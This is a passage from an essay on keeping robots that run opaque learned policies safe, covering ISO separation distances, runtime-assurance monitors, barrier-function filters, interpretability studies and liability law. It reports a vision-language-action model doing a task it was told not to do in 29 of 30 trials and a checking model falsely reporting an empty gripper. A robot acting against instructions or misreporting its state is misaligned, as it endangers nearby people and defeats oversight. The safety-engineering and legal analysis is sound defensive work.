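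Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then brakes for 0.3 s. In those 0.4 s the person covers 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking, which brings the total to 0.89 m before any margin for error. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses margins of 8 cm for reach and 2 cm for each of the two positions, which would increase the distance to 1.01 m.

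The walking speed in this example comes from the standard. According to Bricher and Müller, integrators who cannot measure how fast a person is moving must assume 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre and 2 m/s at closer range. They must also use the longest possible reaction time, not the average. Bricher and Müller measured the reaction time of a camera system by flashing a lamp at it. The delay was longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to go through most of its processing twice. In the example above, another tenth of a second would add 26 cm.

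An engineer can also use the rule to find the highest safe speed at a given distance. With the person 0.6 m away, the robot in the example could still move at 0.65 m/s. Factories often use a simpler system. The cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed while both are empty, slows in proportion as someone crosses the outer field, and stops when they enter the inner one. More elaborate systems compute everywhere the person and the robot could reach in the next moments, and let the robot keep working as long as these two regions don't overlap. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that this allows work to continue with a person only about 0.2 m away.

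The 2025 edition makes calculating this distance mandatory. The integrator needs to know the robot's speed, delay and braking, all of which can be measured with a stopwatch and a tape measure, but doesn't need to know anything about the learned policy.

### Handing over while recovery is still possible

Fixed distances suit an arm bolted to a factory floor, but a machine that drives, flies or walks needs a check that continuously accounts for its own motion. In one family of such checks, called runtime assurance, a monitor watches the machine while the main controller runs it, and hands control to a simple backup before the situation becomes irrecoverable.

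*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected that it was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system had no information about why the pilot wasn't pulling up and needed none, because it only had to calculate whether there was still room for its own manoeuvre.

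The central distinction in runtime assurance, as Hobbs and colleagues draw it, is between states that break no rule and the smaller set of safe states, from which the machine can go on obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine inside the smaller set.

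Many times a second, the main controller proposes a command and the monitor predicts where that command would take the machine. The monitor then checks whether the backup could still bring the machine from there to a safe state, one in which it is expected to do no harm, such as standing still. The command goes through if the backup could do so; otherwise, the backup takes over. A machine that starts in a recoverable state and only takes steps that leave it in one stays recoverable.

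*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this type for robot arms that run on learned policies. At every step, the monitor adds a complete stopping movement to the next stretch of the planned movement and checks the two together. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping movement that passed. It brakes along the path the policy had already chosen, because swerving could put the arm in positions that never occurred in training, where the policy is more likely to make mistakes.

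The backup can be much less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex, the classic design for such a handover. A policy that cooks dinner may need billions of weights, while its backup only has to put down the pan and stop. Engineers can examine the backup completely, and they don't have to do so again when the company updates the policy. This answers part of the sceptic's case, which relied on the old injury figures going out of date with each update. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that the method adds to confidence in the main controller and does not replace it.

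The amount of performance lost under this arrangement depends on the backup. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that a Simplex monitor can leave the main controller in charge only within the region from which engineers have shown that the backup can recover. If their proof covers a small region, the monitor intervenes often and the main controller is of little use. They propose having several backups and choosing among them according to the circumstances.

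Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) take the separation further in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certifying only the recovery and proving nothing about the main behaviour. They compute a tube of states around the path that the recovery controller is meant to follow. If the machine switches to that controller anywhere inside the tube, its deviation from the path, measured in a suitable way, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt), where t is the time since the switch and γ is a rate fixed in advance. With γ at 1 per second, at most 14% of the deviation is left after two seconds. The method repeatedly recovered a full-size racing car that was driving at the limit of its grip in the rain.

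### Capping speed by the distance left

A handover is abrupt, and a robot that keeps stopping gets little done. A safety filter can intervene more gently. This separate program checks each command from the learned policy and changes or blocks any that would break a set limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is easiest to understand in one dimension.

Suppose an arm moves straight towards a wall, and let h be the distance left before a point it must not pass. The arm is safe as long as h is not negative. Its approach speed v is the rate at which h shrinks, so dh/dt = −v. The barrier condition is

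dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. It lets the distance shrink quickly while there is plenty of it, and only slowly when there is little. Substituting −v for dh/dt gives

v ≤ αh

The arm's approach speed may not exceed a constant, α, times the remaining distance. If α is 2 per second, the cap is 0.5 m/s with 0.25 m left and 0.1 m/s with 0.05 m left. An arm that always moves at the cap closes the gap as h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is the starting distance. After one second, a gap of 0.25 m has shrunk to about 3.4 cm, and in theory it never reaches zero.

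At a distance of 0.25 m, the filter passes a policy command of 0.3 m/s unchanged but reduces a command of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s. When the robot has many joints and several limits apply at once, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted command closest to the policy's original command. The policy still controls everything that doesn't affect the limits.

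The derivation also shows that the engineer has to choose α to suit the brakes. The cap falls as the arm nears the wall, and to stay under it the arm must slow down at a rate of α²h, which is 1 m/s² at a distance of 0.25 m. If the brakes can provide only half that deceleration, the arm will exceed the cap.

Unlike a wall, a person may walk towards the robot. If they do so at speed v_h, the gap shrinks at v + v_h, and the cap becomes v ≤ αh − v_h. At 0.25 m from someone walking at 1.6 m/s, the cap is −1.1 m/s, so the robot would have to back away at at least 1.1 m/s. It could approach only when the gap was more than 0.8 m. A filter tuned for stationary obstacles would therefore give a false sense of security around people.

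Parma, Tonola and colleagues designed a filter that applies ISO 10218's separation rule and tested it on a real industrial arm (*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, 2026). The filter uses a person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot would come if the robot had to make a worst-case stop. The better of the two versions they tried adjusted the robot's speed and limited how far it moved off its planned path. Its average deviation from that path was 63% smaller than the other version's.

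The one-dimensional case is a little misleading because the engineer can write down h immediately. For a machine with dozens of joints, finding a function that does the same job is itself a hard problem, as Berrueta and colleagues note. The function has to guarantee that some permitted command always exists, even when the robot is moving fast and its motors are at their limit.

### Shields for learning agents

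In the 1990s, the American computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, which pairs a complicated controller with a simple one. They did so partly to let engineers try new control software on a running system without risking a crash. At that time, people usually wrote the complicated controller themselves.

Confinement matters more when a program learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving a score, because it may have to do something dangerous many times before it learns not to. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues wrote the safety rule in formal logic and used it, with a simplified model of the surroundings, to compute a program they called a shield. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions at each moment or checks the action the learner has picked and replaces it if it is unsafe. The learner can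 explore freely among the remaining actions.

This kind of shield works best when the world has distinct steps and states, as in a board game or a grid of rooms. Later researchers adapted it to continuous motion, and the result looks much like runtime assurance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shield uses the learned policy as long as it calculates that the system can recover from its current state. Otherwise, it switches to a simple backup that steers the system back to a region where engineers have verified that it can stay. The proof of safety relies only on the backup and on an estimate of the uncertainty in the model of the system's motion.

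The proof does not depend on the policy, so it still holds while the policy is changing, which matters for Rachum-Twaig's worry about robots that keep learning after sale. The same shield can limit many robots that have learned different habits, provided that their bodies and sensors remain alike.

### Envelopment

Philosophers have made a more general version of the engineers' argument. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) borrows the term "envelope" from robotics, where it means the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had already used the term to explain why some robots succeed. A dishwasher cleans plates well because people built a closed box around a simple mechanism. A humanoid robot at a sink would have to handle whatever was in it, and might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or wash a tablet computer.

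Robbins turns Floridi's explanation of when robots work into a test of when people may use an opaque machine. They need to know its training data, its possible inputs and outputs, its purpose, and the boundaries within which it operates. If they know these, they don't need to know its reasoning. One of his examples is a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or not. Doctors can use it without an explanation, and demanding one might make it worse, because it works well partly by not using reasons that people could put into words. But they need to know that the training photographs came mostly from fair-skinned patients, so that they don't rely on the program for other patients.

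Boundaries matter most for robots. A robot vacuum cleaner works on one floor of a home, which its owner can check for anything likely to cause trouble. A robot that guides blind people around a city could encounter almost anything. Robbins suggests that even if people knew only that a machine had spinning blades and swinging hammers, they could still use it against other robots in a protected arena.

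Robbins adds that if a machine may meet situations nobody has thought of, its outputs must be harmless in all of them. Nobody can list everything a household humanoid will see or be asked to do, so by this test its makers would have to limit what it can do, as the engineers' force limits do. A light, slow robot that can't reach the stove might pass, but one strong enough to lift an adult probably wouldn't.

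Robbins accepts that many machines will fail the test, and he holds that people should not use them. These include self-driving cars on ordinary roads. To envelop those cars, a city would have to ban pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers from the streets and fit the road signs with transmitters. Here Robbins is close to the sceptic, though he would allow the same car on a closed track.

Robbins's reply to the claim that such caution leads to deaths is weak. He points out that enveloped AI has plenty of valuable uses, which is true, but those uses don't help the people whom human drivers will kill in the meantime. Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle, that refusing a machine also carries risks, applies here. Envelopment has its own danger, which Floridi raised and Robbins takes seriously. People may rebuild homes and streets to suit machines and then find that they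 have less freedom in them.

Robbins set aside general-purpose machines as a distant prospect, noting that robots had only just learned to open a door. Companies are now developing humanoids that take spoken instructions for many kinds of household chores, so general-purpose machines have become the difficult case.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these methods avoid the need to predict what the policy will do by relying on answers to easier questions. Those answers can still be wrong, and then the guarantee fails even if the mathematics is correct.

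A filter acts on measurements, which can be wrong. Barak Or, who founded a company in this field, gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s in the review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026). With a delay of 0.25 s, brakes that slow it by 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m to stop. If a pallet blocks its view and its sensors can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor, it should brake. But if its map is out of date and shows two metres of clear floor, the filter will calculate correctly from the wrong distance and let the robot drive on.

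The proofs deal with this by assuming a bound on the error. Römer and colleagues assume that measured positions are off by no more than a known amount and that people move no faster than a set limit. The second assumption is reasonable in a factory. ISO's (2010) standard on where to place safeguards based its approach speeds on walking and reaching, and did not consider running, jumping or falling. In a home with small children, all three happen daily. The robot in the earlier example would need 1.45 m of separation, instead of 0.89 m, from a child running towards it at 3 m/s.

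How the system detects people also matters. A light curtain doesn't identify anything, so it stops the robot for a person or a cardboard box alike, and engineers know how it fails. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to recognise people and individual body parts in camera images, which let their robot finish a task up to 15% faster than with conventional safety equipment. They state that theirs is not a certified safety system. If a filter depends on a learned model to recognise people, nobody may be able to explain why it missed one, and the engineer has moved the problem from the robot's decisions to its detection of people without solving it.

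A second source of error is the model of the robot's dynamics, meaning how its body responds to commands. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real machine differs significantly from it. An arm takes longer to stop when it is stretched out and carrying a heavy load, so for robots without a built-in limit on stopping time or distance, the 2025 standard requires makers to measure stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of full speed, load and reach. The conditions that Berrueta and colleagues have in mind, such as tyres about to slide, are harder to measure. Models are least reliable in those conditions, which are also where a fast robot is most likely to need its guarantee. Certifying only the recovery helps, because the recovery can be gentle, but its model must still be accurate about conditions such as the grip of a wet road.

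Most machine-safety rules also assume that the machine is harmless once it is off. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption for legged robots in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall over, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as its balancing software keeps working.

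The four Siemens engineers built a workstation for a Unitree G1, the model that kicked the boy in Xinjiang, with a light curtain across the open side. They could assess everything up to the stop signal by established methods. In the Siemens reference design they used for comparison, the controller that decides to stop should fail dangerously about five times in a billion hours, and switches then cut the power. They could give no failure rate for the humanoid's last step, in which its own software has to bring it to a standstill without falling. Ding and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet certify that step. Runtime assurance depends on a backup that is supposed to be simple and verified, but the backup in a walking robot isn't simple.

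The weakest assumption may be that the list of hazards is complete. Engineers can set limits only for harms that someone has thought of, so confinement still depends on foresight. ISO (2025) confines the second part of ISO 10218 to significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee. It also excludes consumer products, medical uses, service robots that the public can approach, and machines that lift people. These include many of the uses in which an unexplainable robot would be closest to someone vulnerable. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), says that designers can apply the same principles to robots outside the standard, but no one is obliged to. Sárosi likewise found that safety standards for humanoids lagged behind the technology.

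This is less of a problem for harms that a robot does with its body, because there are few of them and one limit on force covers a blow whether it is caused by a policy error, a loose cable or a software update. But a filter checks distances, speeds and forces, and many harmful acts break no limit on any of these. As Or points out, a barrier function doesn't determine whether an action makes sense or whether the rules of the place permit it. Rachum-Twaig's security robot could lock a family member in by turning the key slowly, with very little force and nobody within two metres. Its makers could prevent this by giving the robot no control over the locks, but only if they had thought of locks as a hazard.

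## The case that opacity is a design choice

The sceptic and the safety engineer disagree about what to do with a robot that nobody can explain. Other writers object to starting with such a robot. They argue that makers choose opaque designs because they perform better, so makers can't later claim that the results were unforeseeable. On this view, the first precaution is to choose or build a robot that people can understand.

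### Abstraction choices

The legal scholar Cecil Abungu makes this argument in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. It starts from abstraction, the engineering habit of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. In an example Abungu borrows from Selbst and two co-authors, the designer of a coffee machine treats water and beans as the inputs and coffee as the output, and leaves out where the water and beans come from. An abstraction choice is a decision about what to leave out. Engineers often make these choices without stating them, for reasons such as efficiency, marketing and existing law.

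When developers train a neural network only for accurate outputs, they don't train it to reach those outputs in a way people can follow. They also choose how much freedom a system has. With reinforcement learning, for example, they let it find its own way to a high score. Abungu says developers could use decision trees, written rules or shallow neural networks instead, but often don't because these are less accurate or harder to scale up. Abungu argues that if developers choose performance over intelligibility, the law shouldn't let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

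Abungu argues that even if opacity comes from the nature of complex systems and the limits of what designers can know, building such a system is itself a decision, especially when developers ignore risks they know about. Companies may point to their spending on interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Abungu regards this as repair work on systems they built for accuracy first. Companies also can't defend themselves just by showing that the whole industry builds the same way, because courts have held that an industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care.

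Opacity can fairly be called a choice only if the designer had an alternative. A firm whose robot sorts parcels in a cage could probably have written rules for it. But written rules can't cover everything a tidying robot might meet in an unfamiliar living room, so a company that refused to use learned models would have no tidying robot to sell. For such products, the argument comes close to the sceptic's position.

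### A change at the start of a lawsuit

Abungu's proposal applies when someone injured by a highly autonomous AI system sues its developer for negligence in the United States. It would change the duty stage of the case, when a judge decides whether the developer owed the injured person a duty of care.

Under the proposal, courts would keep existing law where it favours injured people, as in Oregon, where judges in effect presume at this stage that the harm was foreseeable. Elsewhere, judges would stop asking whether the developer could have foreseen the particular accident. They would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it was caused by the system's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (the system pursuing something its developers didn't intend). Juries would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote a result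 of that carelessness.

The second part would change the law most in states such as New York, whose judges look at the details of each case before recognising a duty. Abungu imagines a hospital whose AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In New York, the developer could argue that no one could have anticipated the error, and a judge might dismiss the case before a jury heard it. Under the proposal, the patient's family would only have to show at this stage that a malfunction caused a personal injury. The same would apply to a household robot that hit a visitor. The developer could still win by showing that it had designed, tested and deployed the robot with reasonable care.

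Abungu's proposal would leave the law on breach unchanged. If Rachum-Twaig is right that breach is the harder part of a robot case, the proposal would bring more victims' cases before a jury without helping the jury judge the developer's precautions.

The abstraction argument could be more useful at the breach stage than Abungu suggests. A claimant could argue that the careless act was choosing an opaque policy when a more intelligible design would have done the job. The burden B in the Hand formula would then include the performance lost by switching to that design. Engineers can measure that loss, even if they can't estimate the probability of an unexplainable accident.

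### What the maker could have found out

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that what anyone can foresee about an AI system depends on how thoroughly its maker has investigated it. Each trained model is different, so the only way to find out what one has learned is to study it. The paradox is that makers have the access and the money to do this but the least incentive, because a maker that finds a dangerous tendency can no longer say it didn't know.

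Rane's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. According to Rane, the car's system did not account for jaywalking, and it is still unclear whether it would have failed with every jaywalker or only with kinds of people missing from its training data. Uber could have discovered the problem without understanding the system's inner workings, by moving a dummy across a test track away from any markings. Rane argues that a maker who could have run such a test shouldn't benefit from having skipped it. This claim is narrower than the view, which some people hold, that proven reliability can replace explanation altogether.

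Rane therefore proposes that courts presume that AI systems are less predictable than people, and that nobody should use them where their decisions could seriously harm someone. Makers could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full account of how the system behaves, letting independent testers try it on a representative sample of its real uses, and opening the data and code to inspection. They would need a further review before putting the system to a new use.

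These conditions suit a car better than a home robot that accepts any instruction, because nobody knows what a representative sample of the robot's uses would be. Rane also suggests that a car company might shift some responsibility to pedestrians by labelling its cars as self-driving, so that people expect erratic behaviour, though a label does little for a pedestrian who is already in the road.

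### Robots that people can read

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A short decision tree is interpretable because anyone can follow the branches that led to its output without a separate explanation. Abungu cites Rudin's paper to illustrate the kind of transparent model that a broader duty of care might encourage.

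A robot that works from camera images has far too many inputs for a short decision tree. Engineers can instead divide its software into modules that pass readable results to one another. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm built this way. Its perception module measures distances, identifies the objects on a table and turns an instruction about serving crackers into a goal such as On(crackers, tray). A planner searches for movements that reach the goal without a collision, and a controller carries them out.

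Shen and colleagues compared this modular system with π0.5-DROID, a VLA trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of robot. In 165 trials, some of them simulated, the modular system succeeded 98 times and the VLA 55 times. The developers ran some of the trials, but the modular system also led by 42 to 27 in the 75 trials that an outside team ran on its own robot. The VLA did slightly better on the simplest tasks, with 27 successes in 40 trials to the modular system's 22, but on tasks with several steps it succeeded in only 6 of 40, while the modular system succeeded in 23.

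On a large simulated benchmark, the modular system averaged 46.1%, while a VLA trained on data from the same family of simulators reached 60.1%. A company that can collect training data closely matched to the job may therefore lose about 14 percentage points by choosing the more readable design. The gap doesn't reflect readability alone, since the modular system used no robot training data.

In other experiments, readable structure improved performance. In *NS-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a VLA an explicit list of steps, and its success rate on a real robot rose from 40% to 60%. *SkipVLA* (2026) describes a system that hands some steps to a conventional planner. In three real pick-and-place tasks, it succeeded more often than either of two VLAs alone, and cut the onboard computer's energy use by an average of 29% with one and 52% with the other. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*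 (2026), a system that separated perception from step-by-step planning completed between 90.3% and 99.5% of household tasks in two simulators.

These results weaken Abungu's assumption that developers have to give up performance to gain intelligibility, but they strengthen the case against a developer who chose an opaque design anyway. For tabletop jobs with several steps, switching to an intelligible design may impose almost no burden. The experiments don't show the same for a robot that walks among people or lifts them.

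A robot that is easier to understand can also be less safe. Shen and colleagues' modular arm looks at the table once and then carries out its whole plan, even if someone reaches for a cracker in the meantime. The VLA is harder to understand, but it keeps taking in new images as the robot moves. A maker who chose the modular arm would need a separate safety filter to detect the person's hand.

Several of the modules are opaque. A vision-language model produces the goal On(crackers, tray), and nobody may be able to say why it identified a packet as crackers. *PLanAR* (2026) reports tests of eight such models on a sorting task with a real robot. In one common failure, the model checking the robot's work reported that the object was not in the gripper after the robot had picked it up. Such a report is easy to read but false. Dividing the robot into modules helps because a person can compare each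 report with what is on the table.

### Looking inside a VLA

Makers who want to keep a VLA can try to interpret it after training. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined individual artificial neurons, each of which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's calculation when active. They worked out which words each list made more likely and picked out groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "low". They then held a group at a chosen level of activity while the robot worked.

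In simulation, turning up the "fast" neurons made the arm's movements about 28% larger on average than turning up the "slow" ones. The researchers then had a real arm carry a toy penguin to a basket ten times under each setting. Turning up the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, but turning up the "high" ones made little difference. In the speed test on the real arm, only the "slow" neurons had the intended effect. That test measured only the steered model's outputs, while the arm carried out the unsteered movements.

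Steering is a weaker precaution than a safety filter for controlling speed, because turning up the "slow" neurons only makes slower movements more likely. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the meaning of a neuron's output can change between models and tasks. Steering would be more valuable for qualities that a filter can't measure, such as gentleness with a frightened pet, but they did not test any.

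Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether a VLA heads for the object it has to fetch or repeats a path to where that object used to be. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task, then inserted the recording into the same model while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. The robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene if the activity represented "pick up the cup", and repeated the old path if the activity represented a set of positions.

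The model π0.5 repeated the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The rate was much lower in two of the other four VLAs, at 52.1% and 57.0%. On a real arm, the inserted activity made the robot do the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 trials with one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. The robot never did this without the insertion. With the object moved 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials.

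This may help explain why VLAs that do well on a benchmark often fail after someone moves an object a few centimetres. If so, a household could keep the laundry basket where it stood during the demonstrations. But without the inserted activity, the real arm did go to the moved object, so anyone who took the finding to mean that the robot ignores its camera images would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

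The result about instructions is more worrying for safety. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction from the models' internal activity with over 99% accuracy, yet the instruction often had little effect on what the robot did. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. An inspector who could clearly detect the prohibition in the model's internal activity might wrongly conclude that the robot would obey it.

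Simplifying a model's activity can also remove information essential to the robot's task. Grant and colleagues trained a second network to re-express π0.5's activity as a small number of features, some of which they could name. In one version, they averaged the activity over the 50 positions that make up a planned stretch of movement. The simplified activity still accounted for more than 95% of the variation, but when they put it back into the model, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Yampolskiy's trade-off between accurate and comprehensible explanations can therefore be severe in practice.

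Neither team tested whether seeing these readings helped people predict the robot's next movement, which someone standing beside it needs to do. The field is also young. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) reported no earlier study that systematically traced how VLAs process different kinds of altered instruction.

### Explanations before and after an accident

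An explanation can prevent an accident only if it comes before the movement and a person or program can act on it. The modular arm has an advantage here. In the real-world tasks that Shen and colleagues timed, it spent between 7 and about 20 seconds looking and planning, and had a complete plan before it moved. The VLA they compared it with produces 15 commands at a time and runs at 15 steps a second, so it plans only about one second ahead. Its commands are joint speeds, so an observer can't tell from them what the robot is trying to do.

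A separate program could read the modular robot's plan and block certain steps, including some that a safety filter would miss. For example, if Rachum-Twaig's security robot had a planner, it would need a step such as Lock(door) to lock a family member in, and the program could block that step.

The designers might not even need to think of locks, because a planner of this kind can combine only the skills someone has given it. Shen and colleagues' system could pick and place objects, and they later added wiping. Designers can therefore list what the robot may do instead of every way it might cause harm. Harm is still possible, since a robot that can only pick things up and put them down could put a knife in a cot.

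Other explanations help only after something has gone wrong. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced all 55 failures to a module. Grasping caused 31, errors about an object's shape 13, the vision-language model 6 and the planner 5. *NovaPlan* (2026) describes a procedure for this, which saves the output of every stage and assigns the failure to the first stage whose output the next one couldn't reliably use. Tracing a failure can't undo an injury the robot has caused, but the maker can learn from it what to repair in every other copy.

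Investigators need a record to work from. An event recorder, the robot's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, would have to save the camera images, the instruction, the joint positions, the commands and the version of the policy. For policies such as π0.5, which start from random noise when they generate a movement, it would also have to save the noise, because rerunning the policy on the same images with different noise can produce a different movement. Grant and colleagues reused the original noise when they replayed tasks on the real arm.

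With such a record, engineers could learn something about the cause without interpreting the weights. If Figure had a full recording of the alleged refrigerator punch, its engineers could edit the reflection out of the steel door, run the images through the policy again and see whether the command to punch disappeared. If it did, they would have found a trigger to test for in other kitchens, even if they couldn't say why the policy responded to it.

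An injured person may never see the recording. Rane points out that car companies treat data about their systems as proprietary, so claimants' lawyers can't easily find out what went wrong. Abungu notes that American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct left the claimant without evidence. In one of the cases Abungu cites, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw how it happened. The Supreme Court of California made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could similarly shift the burden to a robot maker that left out a recorder, although this would be easier if the law already required one.

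## The case for fixed duties and liability in place of foresight

If the law requires a specific feature, such as a recorder, a court can check after an accident whether the robot had it. The court doesn't need to know why the robot moved or what its maker could have foreseen. Rachum-Twaig would base liability for unexplainable robots on a short list of such duties. Other writers would leave the choice of precautions open and make one party pay for the injuries.

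### Monitor, brake and patch

Rachum-Twaig lists three duties: monitoring the robot, building in an emergency brake, and supporting and patching it after sale. If a company neglects one of them and its robot hurts someone, the court presumes that the company was negligent. If the company has met all three, the injured person has to prove negligence in the usual way and can't rely on product liability, the branch of law under which manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Rachum-Twaig calls the duties "quasi-safe-harbors" because a company that meets them gains some protection but can still be held liable.

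The idea for monitoring comes from computer security. Defenders can't describe future attacks on a network in advance, so they use programs that learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. A robot's monitor would do the same for the robot's behaviour. Rachum-Twaig doesn't want the monitor to block everything unexpected, since people buy these robots to handle situations that nobody planned for. After an alarm, the company would have to warn anyone the robot might hurt. It would also have to keep the monitor from exposing personal data about the people around the robot, which will take some care if the robot has cameras in a bedroom.

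The brake is a control that shuts the robot down or turns off its AI. Fitting one doesn't settle who is liable, because someone still has to use it, and the right person may be the user in the room or a company monitoring remotely. Stopping a robot can itself be negligent. If a robot is holding a patient halfway out of bed, an operator who cuts its power without looking may cause the patient to fall. Rachum-Twaig accepts that stopping would sometimes be unreasonable, in which case nobody should be liable for letting the robot continue.

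Patching resembles a car recall, except that when robots keep learning after sale, a fault in one may not exist in the others. Designers would therefore use the monitors' reports to decide whether to repair one robot or recall them all.

Designers have most of the duties, as they must build the monitor and the brake, issue patches and organise any recall. An operator, such as the spa with robotic masseuses, would respond to alarms, warn its clients and stop a misbehaving machine. Rachum-Twaig gives end-users no separate list of duties, but would hold liable whoever was best placed to act after an alarm. This might be a parent who heard the alarm and left the robot running with the children.

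The duty to fit a brake is the easiest of these for a court to check. Monitoring is harder, because a company can set the alarm threshold so high that the alarm almost never sounds. If the court then asks whether a lower threshold would have been reasonable, it must again compare the burden of a precaution with an unknown probability of harm. A regulator or standards body could avoid this by fixing the details in advance, such as how large a deviation must trigger the alarm. It would still have to choose details that work, and engineers would need to test whether monitors and brakes let anyone step in fast enough.

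A company might also neglect a duty that had nothing to do with the accident. Suppose it sells a robot without any patching service, and the robot hits someone on its first day, before any patch could have existed. Rachum-Twaig says both that failing to meet the duties leads to liability and that it creates a presumption of negligence. Under a presumption, the company could perhaps avoid liability by showing that a patching service would not have prevented the accident. Under automatic liability it would pay anyway, which is simpler but looks more like a fine for breaking a rule.

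If everyone has met their duties and the robot still breaks someone's arm, the injured person bears the cost unless they can prove carelessness some other way. The monitor's records might help them do so. Rachum-Twaig accepts that some victims will go without compensation, disagreeing with the legal scholar David Vladeck, who argued that the law should compensate every injury an AI system causes.

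### Sending the bill to one party

Strict liability would compensate more of these people, and it would also affect how much owners use their robots. Suppose a shop's delivery robot earns $3 a trip and, however carefully the shop runs it, causes injuries and damage averaging $4 a trip. Under negligence law, a careful shop pays nothing for this harm and sends the robot out all day. Under strict liability, the shop loses an average of $1 a trip, so it will give up the robot, keep only the deliveries that earn more than $4, or choose quieter streets where accidents cost less.

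The American economist Steven Shavell set out this difference in 1980. Under strict liability, courts don't have to examine the activity level. The shop decides which trips are worth making, and it has earnings figures that a judge would lack.

The shop also doesn't need to know the probability of harm in advance. If it runs a large fleet, it can learn from the bills roughly how often accidents happen and on which routes. Liability works much less well for rare disasters. A company with assets of $10 million can lose no more than that, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 million accident than a $10 million one.

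Rachum-Twaig notes that even under strict liability, American courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable when they decide whether the defendant's activity legally caused it. A blow from a robot arm should count as foreseeable, but damage that a household robot does to its owner's reputation might not.

### If nobody knows more than anyone else

Rachum-Twaig's main objection is about who should pay. In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff argued that strict liability should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. For a toaster, that is the manufacturer, but Rachum-Twaig argues that there may be no such party for a robot whose behaviour cannot be explained. A hospital may know more than its patient about the risks of robotic surgery, and a parent may know more than the manufacturer about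 the children a robot is watching. But often all of them are equally ignorant of what the robot will do, and then strict liability has no advantage over other rules.

In a 1992 article that Rachum-Twaig cites, Shavell answered the objection that liability is pointless when people don't know what harm they might cause. He argued that people who must pay for all the harm they cause have the right incentive to find out about it, so liability can reduce their ignorance.

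Suppose a robot maker could spend $1 million on trials that have a one in four chance of revealing a fault. The fault would cause injuries costing $10 million but can be fixed for $2 million, so finding it saves $8 million. On average the trials save $2 million, twice what they cost. Under strict liability the maker would have to pay for the injuries, so it gains that saving and runs the trials. A maker that has to pay only for faults it should have known about may skip the trials and hope to persuade a court that nobody could have known.

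Rachum-Twaig replies that with AI-based robots, information about the risks may be impossible to obtain. Making designers pay for risks they can't learn about might only lead them to build fewer robots than is good for society.

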